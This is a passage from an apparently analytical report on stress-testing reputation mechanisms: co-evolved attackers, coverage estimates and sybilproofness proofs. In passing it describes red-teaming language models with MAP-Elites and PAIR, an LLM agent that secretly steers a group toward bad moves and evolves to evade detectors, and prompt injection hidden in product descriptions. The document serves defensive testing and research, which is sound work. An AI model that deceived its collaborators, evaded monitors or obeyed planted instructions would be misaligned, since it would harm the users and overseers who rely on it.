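They then ran the search in rounds, evolving each new program to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the share of unfamiliar human-written programs that the winners could beat or tie rose steadily. It rose even when each round used only the latest winner as an opponent. Using all earlier winners mainly reduced cycling, with 77% fewer trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

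Programs from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, although their code did not become more alike. Kumar and colleagues call this a weak pressure towards one general-purpose behaviour. The trend appeared only in averages over many runs, and full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds according to their fitted curve.

In Simione and Nolfi's terms, this is progress against new opponents. But the human-written programs were fixed, and nobody wrote them to beat the evolved ones. KataGo also beats nearly every opponent that hasn't trained specifically against it, yet it has a weakness that opponents trained against it can exploit. Evolving a new program against each final winner would show whether the winners have a similar hidden weakness.

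Training against an opponent that keeps learning seems to help language models too. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that defenders trained alongside a learning attacker did better on held-out tests than defenders trained against a frozen one.

### What carries over to reputation mechanisms

In some ways Go was an easy case for the defender. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, while a dishonest seller can open accounts, write reviews, bribe buyers or wait. The designer of a reputation mechanism must also protect honest users, which rules out some defences that would work against attackers.

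In other ways KataGo had the harder task. Its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, so it has plenty of room to memorise the shape of a particular ring. A reputation formula with two settings has much less room, so it will probably overfit less to small details. But the 61-day hold shows that even one setting can overfit when it marks a boundary that the attacker can cross. Simple formulas are also more likely to have no setting that stops a given attack. They then lose to old and new attackers alike, so the gap between the two results is small even though the losses are large.

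A site can also change what attackers are able to do, for example by holding payments until delivery or charging for new accounts. Changes like these can stop many variations of an attack at once, including ones nobody has tried. KataGo doesn't have this option because it can't forbid its opponents from forming rings.

The Go attackers could also practise freely, playing huge numbers of games against an exact copy of the defender and querying its neural network for its next move. A cheat on a live site uses up an account or some goods with each attempt, unless he can build a good simulation of the site. The percentages from Go therefore don't predict how often attacks on a marketplace will succeed. The warning about tests still applies, since a program that beats every attacker it has met may lose to the next one.

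### Tests that expose the gap

#### Every version against every version

In the 1990s, Cliff and Miller proposed playing the best individual of each generation against the opponents of all earlier generations, to make scores comparable between rounds. Applied to a reputation mechanism, this gives a table of losses with one row for each version of the mechanism and one column for each version of the attacker.

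| Failure | What the table of losses looks like | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Losses to old attackers fall and rise again at regular intervals | Mixtures, old opponents |
| Forgetting | Low losses to recent attackers, high losses to old ones | Old opponents, older training data |
| Disengagement | Rows or columns with nearly identical values | Weaker opponents, finer scores |
| Narrow specialisation | Low losses to all earlier attackers | More varied attackers; the table can't detect it |

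The last row looks the same as success, as it did for the Go program after nine rounds. A good table therefore shows only that the designer should go on to the other tests. This test takes little compute because it needs no new search.

#### Withheld families of attack

The tester hardens the mechanism against all but one family of attacks, leaving out, for example, everything that uses new accounts, and then measures the loss that family causes. Repeating this for each family gives a rough idea of how well the mechanism will resist a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The owner can still harden the mechanism against every family before using it.

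Changing only the numbers within a known attack is an easier test, but it would have caught the 61-day hold. It might also have caught KataGo's problem, since most of the new attacks were variations on one idea. Neither test can include an attack family that the tester hasn't listed.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*. Four language-model agents choose chess moves by vote, and one of them secretly argues for bad moves. The researchers trained a separate detector on early versions of this deception and tested it on stronger, unseen versions. When the detector excluded the agents it flagged, the team ended its games in about as good a position as with no imposter. But the stronger imposters had evolved to evade earlier detectors, so an imposter trained against the finished detector might do better.

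#### Fresh attackers

Several independent searches are better than one, especially if they start from different places or use different methods. In Go, an attacker that started from an early copy of the old attacker found the gift attack, while those that started from later copies kept finding ring attacks. If ten searches all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that a search of this kind succeeds less than 26% of the time.

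The same searches should also run against the unhardened mechanism. Without that comparison, a loss of 30 to fresh attackers could mean that the hardening helped a lot or not at all.

Reporting how the loss grows with the attacker's budget is also useful. Tseng and colleagues define robustness partly by the minimum compute an attacker needs to win a given share of games. A marketplace could report how many simulated sales an attacker's search needs to find a way of cheating that earns more than honest trade.

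If the designer changes the mechanism in response to what a fresh attacker found, that attacker becomes a training attacker, and the next test needs a new one.

### When a temporary fit is enough

A site owner could object that none of this matters much, because a real site can change its mechanism. When attackers find a gap, the site closes it, and they have to start looking again. Each version may be badly overfitted while the total damage stays small.

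The example with three checks shows when this works. Suppose attackers need $k$ days to find the gap in a new check, and the site then needs $r$ days to notice and switch. The site loses 1 a day for $r$ days out of every $k+r$, so its average daily loss is

$$\frac{r}{k+r}$$

The best random mixture loses 2/3 a day. Switching is therefore better when the site's reaction time $r$ is less than twice the time $k$ that attackers need to find a new gap ($r<2k$). If fraud takes 14 days to come to light, switching is better only if attackers need more than a week to find each new gap.

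Some of the evidence favours the site. Tseng and colleagues found that in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. None of their tests allowed defences to update while an attacker was still learning, and they suggest studying this. Le Mercier and colleagues designed their detector to adjust to a new deception from only 20 labelled examples, but the cheating would continue while a marketplace established who had cheated in those 20 cases.

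Attackers also learn from each change. After one full cycle they know all three attacks, and they may need only a day to identify the right one. With $k=1$ and $r=14$, the average loss is 0.93, much worse than with the random mixture. A site that keeps bringing back old rules is probably in this position, and it would do better to combine them or choose among them unpredictably.

The argument also assumes that no single round does much harm, which seems reasonable when a seller uses false reviews to gain two places in a ranking. The assumption fails when a seller with a long clean record takes 5,000 advance payments in two weeks and disappears, because he has done all his damage before the first complaint arrives. For attacks like that, the loss to a fresh attacker matters more than how quickly the site can respond.

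## Measuring how much of the attack space was tested

When a search finds no damaging attack, the owner of the site needs to know how much ground it covered. Testers call this coverage, but the word can refer to at least four different measurements. Suppose a tester has searched for attacks on a marketplace where sellers can cheat, post false reports and open new accounts. The tester could describe the coverage in any of these ways:

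| What the tester measures | Example of a result |
|---|---|
| Share of strategies tried | 1% of all attacks |
| Combinations of actions tried | Every pair of actions at every level |
| Kinds of behaviour reached | 12 of the 16 cells in a grid of behaviours |
| Probability of an unseen success | At most a 0.3% chance that the next random attack works |

The same set of tests can score high on one of these measurements and low on another. For example, eleven well-chosen tests can include every pair of actions while trying almost none of the possible strategies. A search can also try billions of strategies that all behave in much the same way.

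### The share of strategies tried

Güneş and colleagues searched 1% of their reduced attack space. With two witnesses and ten false reports, that space contains 14,400 attacks, so 1% is 144 attacks. A random sample of this size has a 1% chance of including the single most damaging attack, and a 9% chance of including at least one of the nine attacks that consist only of ballot stuffing.

A random sample is much more likely to contain a fairly damaging attack than the most damaging one. The chance that $n$ random attacks all fall outside the most damaging share $q$ of the space is about $(1-q)^n$. For 144 attacks, this is 5% when $q$ is 2.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the most damaging attack in the sample is in the top 2.1% of the space.

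This formula doesn't depend on the size of the space. A sample of 144 attacks from the full space of about five trillion would support the same statement, though it would be only about three billionths of a percent of that space. But the top 2.1% of the full space contains more than 100 billion attacks, and some of them may do far more damage than any attack in the sample.

The share tested also depends on how the tester counts the options. An attacker who can start cheating on any of 60 days has 60 options, or 1,440 if the tester counts hours. Thirty trials would then cover 50% of the options counted in days but about 2% counted in hours.

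### Combinations of actions

A tester can instead divide the actions into families, choose a few levels for each, and test every combination of levels within each group of a chosen number of families. Suppose an attack can involve cheating, false praise, false complaints, new accounts and waiting. If each can be absent (0), moderate (1) or heavy (2), there are $3^5=243$ combinations of all five.

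A covering array is a table of tests in which any $t$ columns contain every combination of their levels. The number $t$ is the array's strength. At strength 2, the tests include all nine pairs of levels for any two families. These 11 tests do so for all five families:

| Test | Cheating | False praise | False complaints | New accounts | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
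| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For example, test 8 combines heavy cheating with no false praise, test 4 with moderate false praise, and test 11 with heavy false praise. Test 1 uses an honest seller as a baseline.

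No array with fewer tests would work, according to the tables that Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, published. Four families would need nine tests. Ten families have 59,049 combinations, but 14 tests are enough to cover all the pairs. (The 2010 tables leave open whether 13 would do. As NIST, the US standards institute, explains, the smallest possible size is generally unknown.)

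Testing only pairs makes sense if few problems need three or more factors at once. JMP, which makes statistics software, justifies the method on the grounds that most failures result from interactions between a few components. But that observation comes from testing systems for faults, and an attacker chooses a combination deliberately. None of the 11 tests combines heavy cheating, heavy false praise and heavy false complaints. Covering every combination of three families takes 33 tests, and every combination of four takes 81.

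Even testing all 243 combinations leaves gaps, because they specify how much of each action the attacker uses but not the order. An attacker who trades honestly for 45 days and then cheats for 15 uses the same amounts as one who cheats for 15 days and then trades honestly for 45. The levels can also miss a boundary. If a site holds payments for 61 days and "heavy" waiting means 45 days, no test includes an attacker who waits until day 62. A covering array is therefore more useful as a set of starting points for a search that adjusts the amounts and the order.

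In a market with random buyers, an attack may fail once just by chance. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) gives a more general definition of a covering array that adds a second number, the index, which is the minimum number of times each combination must appear. With an index of 3, every pair of levels would appear in at least three tests.

### Kinds of behaviour

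Attacks with different settings can have the same effect. If buyers ignore all new sellers, opening 20 accounts achieves no more than opening five. Quality-diversity search therefore sorts attacks by what happens when they run, and looks for a good attack of every kind. A search that maximises a single score can keep selecting the same effective family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

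The best-known version, MAP-Elites, stores attacks in a grid. A tester might classify them by the number of accounts that actually made sales (1, 2–5, 6–20 or more) and by the number of days before the first fraud (0, 1–15, 16–60 or more), which makes 16 cells. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored attack at random and change it slightly.
2. Run the new attack and find the cell that matches its behaviour.
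3. Store it if the cell is empty or if it gains more than the attack already there.

Suppose an attack with three accounts first cheats on day 20 and gains 40. A variant that waits until day 50 falls into the same cell but gains only 25, so the search discards it. Another variant waits until day 70 and gains 15, and the search keeps it because its cell was empty. This variant may lead to a way around a 61-day hold on payments, but an ordinary genetic algorithm would probably have dropped it for gaining so little.

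Novelty search, a related method, doesn't need a grid. It rewards attacks for behaving differently from those already found, either alongside or instead of rewarding gain.

Coverage can be measured as the share of cells that contain an attack. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) used this measure in red-teaming, where testers try to make a language model misbehave. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells, PAIR, which refines its prompts step by step, filled 61%, and random search filled 5%.

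On another model, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, but 146 of MAP-Elites' cells had a failure score above 0.5, compared with 73 of PAIR's. Ranking the two methods by coverage would favor PAIR, even though it found half as many serious failures. A report should therefore give both the number of cells filled and the number that contain a profitable attack.

An empty cell may mean that the behaviour is impossible or that the search failed to reach it. A grid based on accounts and days doesn't separate attacks on regular customers from attacks on strangers, so even a full grid may contain only one of the two. *T-MAP* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to attack language-model agents, warns that archive coverage isn't a definitive measure of diversity, and also compares the attacks' actions, wording and meaning.

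A grid can also help the designer decide what to fix. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with a readable strategy so that defenders can sort the attacks into groups. If every profitable attack on a marketplace is in the column for more than 20 accounts, the designer knows to look at account creation first. After the designer changes the mechanism, the tester must rerun the stored attacks, because their gains were measured against the old version.

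### The chance that the next test shows something new

A tester can also estimate how likely it is that one more test would turn up something new. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If $n$ random draws include $f_1$ kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next draw is of an unseen kind is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because the other $n-1$ draws in the sample don't include a draw's kind exactly when that draw is the only one of its kind. The share of such draws therefore shows how often a draw is new compared with the other $n-1$.

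Suppose a tester tries 1,000 random attacks and sorts the profitable ones by how they make money. If 12 ways of making money each appear exactly once, the chance that the next random attack makes money in a new way is about 1.2%.

The estimate can be far off in a sample of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

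$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the error bound is 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 17%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 260,000 draws.

#### Use in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He compared a tester who wants to know how much of a program's behaviour remains unseen to a biologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. In one experiment, he counted each path through the program as a species.

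Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

The fuzzer found no crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the first crash would count as a new species, so the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new species is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. A tester can report this bound even when a search finds nothing.

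The estimate was also much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which is a simpler guide. That time was about 18 minutes after 12 hours of testing but only 31 seconds after 24 hours, even though new paths had become much rarer by then.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with a method called Chao1, which adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ (apart from a small correction) to the number already found, where $f_2$ is the number of paths that appeared exactly twice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with $f_1=447$ and $f_2=70$, so the estimated total was 6,371 and the estimated coverage was 77.6%. After a week the estimated total was only 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392. If the later total is right, the coverage at 12 hours was about 91%.

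*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing estimates of maximum coverage on artificial programs whose correct answer is known. A market small enough to solve exactly could serve the same purpose for a reputation mechanism.

#### When the search adapts

The Good–Turing guarantee requires independent random draws, but most searches use earlier results to choose what to try next. Böhme's fuzzer, which also worked this way, had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. A forecast based on the same statistics put coverage at 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted. A genetic algorithm that suddenly discovers how to use new accounts could exceed its forecast in the same way.

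Böhme found that, despite this bias, the estimates generally became more accurate as testing went on. But they apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, just as a search for attacks covers only the actions it allows.

#### When the tester stops early

A tester who keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it is low enough can easily stop after a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

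The stopping rule can be explained as a betting game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value $u$. Each test multiplies the money by $1+\lambda(u-x)$, where $x$ is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. While the true chance is at least $u$, the game doesn't favour the gambler, so the probability of reaching 20 units during that time is at most 5%. If the gambler reaches 20 units, the tester can stop and conclude that the chance is below $u$.

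With $u=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, each test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and 302 such tests in a row bring it above 20. A single new failure leaves only 1% of the money, so the actual method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of AI agents writing software, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Its bounds were tighter than those based on the Good–Turing estimate.

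A kind of attack seen only once or twice also needs more testing when results vary by chance. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate of cases that have never appeared to include those that have appeared too rarely to judge reliably.

### Why low odds don't stop an attacker

Suppose 1,000 random attacks all fail. If a share $p$ of all attacks works, the probability of 1,000 failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of attacks work. But in a space of five trillion attacks, 0.3% is about 15 billion.

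If only 1,000 attacks in that space worked, a random sample of 1,000 would have about one chance in five million of including any of them. The tester would need about 15 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding one. At a thousand draws per second, that would take about six months.

An attacker needs only one attack that works and doesn't have to search for it at random. Suppose a profitable attack requires the right choice out of ten for each of six settings. A random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working. But if each correct setting raises the attacker's profit a little, he can adjust the settings one at a time and find the attack in about 60 tries.

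Li and colleagues note that software testing usually aims to cover all inputs evenly, while AI testing aims to cover what people will actually do with the system. An attacker's behaviour follows neither distribution. With their method, a tester can sample from one distribution and draw conclusions about another by weighting each result by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. The ratio has to be known and have an upper limit. If the tester samples evenly from five trillion attacks and the attacker always uses the same one, the ratio for that attack is five trillion. The bets must then be so small that the gambler would need trillions of tests to reach 20 units.

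*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) addresses a question closer to the designer's, since it uses observed differences in a program's resource use to estimate the largest possible difference. A tester could similarly use the gains from a sample of attacks to estimate the largest possible gain. But this would work only if the gain from the worst attack follows the same pattern as the sampled gains, and an attack that exploits a separate flaw may fall far outside that pattern.

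The Good–Turing estimate is more useful if each draw is a complete search instead of a single attack. Suppose a tester runs 50 independent searches from random starting points and sorts the best attack from each into a family. If exactly two families appear only once, another search of the same kind has about a 4% chance of ending in a new family. The estimate then accounts for attackers who optimise, but only those who search the way the tester does.

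### A protocol for checking the search itself

Prost has published the most complete design for a test that tries to tell whether attacks fail because the mechanism is sound or because the search for attacks was weak. As of November 2026, he had not run the simulation, so there were no results.

He needs it because his earlier tests with fixed attacks can't settle which rule is best. His system combines several signals about an author into one rank. Under the arithmetic mean of the signals, a large group of fake identities raised a newcomer by 42 percentage points in the ranking. The same attack lowered the newcomer by 62 points when the rule used only the lowest signal, and by 16 points under the geometric mean. Of these two rules, the geometric mean ranked honest authors more accurately. But an attacker who mixes several methods might do better against either of them.

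#### How the attackers evolve

The planned simulation has 10,000 identities, 5% of which belong to attackers. It compares four rules: the lowest signal, the two means, and a rule that uses only the recognition an author's papers receive. A genetic algorithm searches for attacks on each rule. Every attack has a genome, which is a list of settings in five groups:

- **Allocation** divides the attacker's resources among fake identities, collusion rings, floods of generated papers, coordinated assessments and honest work.
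- **Intensity** covers details such as the number of identities or papers.
- **Timing** sets when the attack starts, how long it lasts and when it pauses, which allows oscillation attacks.
- **Beneficiaries** are the accounts whose rank the attack is meant to raise.
- **Entry** is how new identities join, for example through a member who vouches for them or by buying an existing account.

Combining two attacks creates a new one that inherits whole groups of settings. This avoids the mismatched patterns and timings that could arise in Staab and Engel's search.

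The score of attack $s$ against rule $r$ is

$$F_r(s)=\bar G_r(s)-\kappa_c K(s)$$

Here $\bar G_r(s)$ is the average rank gain compared with a second run that uses the same random numbers but in which the attacker's identities behave honestly. This prevents an attacker from scoring well just by doing good work. $K(s)$ is the cost of the attack in rank points. Nobody knows how much real attackers care about these costs, so Prost plans to report results for cost weights $\kappa_c$ of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. At those weights, an attack that gains 12 points and costs 8 would score 12, 8, 4 and −4.

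#### How the search avoids getting stuck

The population of 200 attacks consists of four "islands" of 50. Each island evolves separately and passes its two best attacks to the next island every ten generations, so a strong early attack can't take over the whole population at once. Attacks with similar allocations also share their score, which helps other kinds of attack survive. Prost plans five restarts against each rule.

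He also plans to use a second search method, CMA-ES, which draws new candidates from a probability distribution and keeps reshaping it around the best ones. It can change only the continuous settings, so it takes choices such as the entry method from the best attack the genetic algorithm found.

During evolution, each score is an average of only three simulated runs, so the winner's score may be partly due to luck. Prost will rerun the best attacks with 30 new sets of random numbers and report only those results.

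He estimates that the search will take about 1.2 million simulated runs on a smaller version of the market, or a few hours on a 64-core machine. That equals 200 attacks × 100 generations × 3 runs × 4 rules × 5 restarts, so it doesn't include separate searches for the four cost weights. He will repeat the search against two of the rules with four times the population and three times as many generations. If this longer search gains more than two rank points, he will repeat every search with the larger budget.

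#### How to tell a sound rule from a failed search

Prost plans four checks on a low result:

1. **Known attacks.** The search has to rediscover attacks that he already knows will work. Against the arithmetic mean, for instance, it has to find fake identities that raise a newcomer by at least 40 points when costs don't count. If it misses them, he will treat the search as inadequate for every rule.
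2. **Equal budgets.** Every rule faces the same amount of search.
3. **Local grids.** Around the best attack on each rule, he will take the pairs of settings that matter most and try 20 values of each, or 400 combinations per pair.
4. **Cross-evaluation.** He will try attacks that evolved against one rule on all the others. A rule counts as robust only if none of them gains five points or more.

The check that the search can rediscover known attacks is weaker than it looks, because a fifth of the starting population is the best attacks from his earlier tests, which may include those known attacks. Running the check from a population without the known attacks would solve the problem.

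Five is also a small number of restarts. Even if all five end in the same family of attacks, the chance that another restart would end in a different family could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The second search method helps, but it depends partly on what the first one found.

The protocol does not measure overall coverage, and the local grids cover only the area around attacks the search has already found. A MAP-Elites grid, with the main attack type on one axis and the length of the honest phase on the other, would show which combinations the search never reached.

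#### What would count as success

Prost fixed seven criteria in advance for the rule that uses the lowest signal:

- The best evolved attack gains less than five rank points, and at most a third of what the best one gains under the arithmetic mean.
- The ranks of honest authors match the quality of their work at least 90% as well as under the arithmetic mean.
- The system wrongly punishes fewer than 1% of honest identities, and sends unusual ones to human examination at most twice as often as typical ones.
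- An excellent newcomer reaches the middle of the ranking within 26 weeks in at least 90% of runs. Someone whose work wins recognition late gets there within 26 weeks after recognition begins.
- Colluders and people who endorse papers at random lose by it, while honest assessors gain. The system settles more than half of all honest criticisms.
- Criticisms make up at least 40% of assessments, including among cautious members, and at least 30% of them come from members with below-average reputational capital.
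- Attackers get no more than their share of the places reserved for little-read papers.

The first and last criteria, and the requirement that colluders and random endorsers lose, measure the attackers' success directly. The rest prevent a rule from passing by burdening honest authors, which a search for attacks alone wouldn't reveal. Prost expects the current design may fail several of them. In his earlier simulation, 98% of honest criticisms stayed unsettled because too few independent readers had looked at the criticised papers. The system also sent unusual honest authors to examination nearly three times as often as typical ones.

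Prost acknowledges that the results will only be lower bounds on what attackers can achieve, even with all these checks. The rules also stay fixed while the attackers evolve, so this is a search for attacks against each rule rather than co-evolution.

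## Proofs that bound what any attacker can gain

A proof can limit the gain from every attack its model covers, including attacks that a search would miss. Exact worst-case planning can do this too, but only for markets small enough to solve, while the proofs in this section hold for markets of any size. Each proof limits one kind of gain and relies on assumptions that a real attacker may be able to break.

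### Scores that extra accounts can't raise

A reputation mechanism is sybilproof if nobody gains by opening extra accounts. It is value-sybilproof if extra accounts can't raise the attacker's score, and rank-sybilproof if they can't help him catch up with anyone who was ahead of him.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric mechanism is rank-sybilproof, except the useless one that gives everyone the same score. Traupman explains that a mechanism is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which member is which. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them, is symmetric, but EigenTrust isn't because it gives a few pre-trusted members a special role.

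Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches the proof, which works by copying the network. Suppose Dan has the top score in a network of four members, and Al is behind him:

1. Al opens three accounts, one as a copy of each other member.
2. The copies rate each other and Al exactly as the originals do, and Al rates the copies as he rates the originals.
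3. The network now consists of two identical halves joined at Al. Swapping each original with its copy changes only the names, so a symmetric mechanism must give Dan and his copy the same score.
4. Al owns the copy, so he has drawn level with Dan.

Al controls every new rating, so he needs nobody's help, and he may not need many accounts. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker can add only one account. In an example by Tang, the lowest-ranked of three web pages has a PageRank of 0.21. Its owner adds one fake page and removes the link to a competitor, which raises the page's PageRank to 0.41 and moves it to first place.

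#### Measuring trust from one buyer's position

An asymmetric mechanism can avoid this problem by computing scores from one member's point of view. The max-flow mechanism treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity. A seller's score for a buyer is the most that can flow through these pipes from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose a buyer trusts Ann up to 5 and Bob up to 3. Ann trusts Carl up to 2, and Bob trusts him up to 4. Two units of trust can reach Carl through Ann and three through Bob, so his max-flow score is 5. Carl now opens 1,000 accounts that give him and each other enormous ratings. His score stays at 5, because trust can enter his group of accounts only through Ann's and Bob's ratings, and those haven't changed. Max flow is therefore value-sybilproof.

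The mechanism isn't rank-sybilproof, because Carl can also change the ratings he gives. Suppose Ann trusts Dora up to 3 and Carl trusts her up to 4, so her score is 7. If Carl withdraws his rating, Dora drops to 3 and he overtakes her.

Ranking sellers by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the buyer also prevents this. A chain that passes through Carl reaches him before anyone beyond him, so he can harm only people who already rank below him. But Tang points out that this rule ignores most of the ratings. A seller whom all the buyer's friends trust gets the same score as one whom a single friend trusts.

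Tang also describes Sheldon and Hopcroft's compromise, which scores members by how likely a random walker is to reach them before jumping back to a pre-trusted member. Carl can't raise his own score by adding accounts, since the walker must reach him before it can reach them. He can still lower other people's scores, but he can't overtake anyone whose score was at least twice his.

These results concern the score of one account at a time. Under max flow, each of Carl's 1,000 accounts can have a score of 5, so he could fill a buyer's search results with his own offers, as in Kerr and Cohen's proliferation attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's, meant to stop the most profitable Sybil attacks in networks whose members do work for one another. Sybilproofness also doesn't stop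 a con-man with a single account who earns Ann's and Bob's trust honestly and then cheats the buyer.

### Limiting each rater's influence

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The Influence Limiter*, put a limit on the total damage that fake raters can do. They worked on recommender systems that forecast whether a particular person will like an item. Their method gives each rater $j$ a reputation $R_j$, which starts close to zero, and processes the ratings for an item one at a time. Let $p$ be the forecast before rater $j$'s rating, and $q$ the forecast that the recommender would make after it. The limiter moves the forecast only part of the way:

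$$p'=p+\beta_j(q-p),\qquad \beta_j=\min(1,R_j)$$

Later the person tries the item and gives a verdict, 1 for liking it and 0 for not. The error of a forecast is its squared distance from the verdict. The rater's reputation then changes by

$$\beta_j\,[\text{error}(p)-\text{error}(q)]$$

A rater who improves the forecast gains influence, and one who repeats what the forecast already reflects gains nothing.

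Errors lie between 0 and 1, so one item can lower a rater's reputation by at most $\beta_j$, which is never more than $R_j$. Reputation therefore can't fall below zero. Moving a forecast a fraction of the way towards a worse one does at most that fraction of the harm of moving it all the way, so the harm a rater does to a forecast is never more than the reputation he loses. This gives the bound that, over any number of items, his harm minus his earlier help can't exceed his starting reputation. If 1,000 fake accounts each start at 0.0001, together they can do at most 0.1 units of net harm, a tenth of the error of one completely wrong forecast.

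Honest raters start with the same tiny reputation. Suppose that for every item, the forecast is 0.5 before an honest rater arrives, she would move it to 0.9, and the person then likes the item. The squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01, so her reputation grows by 24% per item. She needs 43 items to reach full influence, and until then the system discards most of the information in her ratings. Allowing for ten times as many fake accounts lowers the starting reputation to 0.00001, which adds only about 11 items.

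Resnick and Sami later proved that any recommender that limits the total harm from $n$ fake accounts to $c$ must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows at least in proportion to $\log(n/c)$.

The proof assumes that each verdict arrives before the rater's next rating. If verdicts take two weeks, an attacker who has earned full influence can mislead the person on 100 items before his reputation falls, doing up to one unit of harm each time. The bound also counts all items equally, so he can earn his influence on cheap products and use it on an expensive one.

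*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proves a similar limit for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The most each honest user can lose grows more slowly than the number of dealings and doesn't depend on the number of users. This limit holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want different things.

### The strongest attacker a model allows

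Cryptographers often prove a protocol secure against an attacker who can make every move the network permits. In *On Robustness of Trust Systems*, Muller, Liu and colleagues (2014) built a similar attacker for trust systems and proved that their model is maximal. This attacker can carry out any feasible attack and can do alone whatever a group of attackers could do together. A proof that a mechanism is safe against this attacker therefore also covers collusion.

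The theorem identifies the attacker that a proof bounding the gain has to cover, but it doesn't limit the gain under any particular mechanism. The model determines which attacks count as feasible. A model that contains only deals and ratings leaves out a seller who writes fake reviews or instructions to the buyer's language model into a product description.

### The least informative ratings

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks Using Information Theory*, asked how far dishonest advisers can reduce what ratings reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and asks one adviser who knows the answer. If the adviser's report is right with probability $a$, it provides

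$$1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information. This is 1 for an adviser who is always right and 0 for one who is right half the time.

If 20% of advisers are dishonest, they do the most damage by always lying. A report is then right with probability 0.8 and still provides 0.28 bits of information. If 70% are dishonest, they do the most damage by lying five times out of seven, which makes a report right exactly half the time, so it provides no information. If they always lied, a buyer who knew this could believe the opposite of what she heard and get 0.12 bits.

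Collusion can help attackers further. Suppose three of a buyer's four advisers are dishonest, and she can't tell which. If the three arrange for one of them to tell the truth and two to lie, the vote is always two against two, so she learns nothing. If each dishonest adviser instead decides separately to lie two thirds of the time, all four advisers sometimes agree, and then she knows that the answer is true.

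No reputation formula can recover information that the reports don't contain, so the measure also limits what any defence can achieve from those reports. However, it assumes a buyer who knows how many advisers are dishonest and how they behave, and who makes the best possible use of their reports. By contrast, if 70% of advisers always lie, a mechanism that simply follows the majority will almost always be wrong when that majority is large. The attack that does the most harm to a real mechanism may therefore be one that the measure ranks as mild.

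### Taking the lowest of several signals

Prost proved a result about mechanisms that measure several signals and use the lowest one as the score. Let $C_{ij}$ be the effect of one unit of gaming action $i$ on signal $j$, and let $c_i$ be the cost of that unit, in points of score. If the attacker uses $g_i$ units of each action, signal $j$ moves from its honest value $s_j^0$ to

$$s_j^0+\sum_i g_i C_{ij}$$

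One of two things must then be true. Either some mix of actions raises every signal by more than the whole mix costs, in which case the attacker's gain grows without limit in the model, or his net gain is at most

$$\max_j s_j^0-\min_j s_j^0$$

which is the imbalance of his honest profile.

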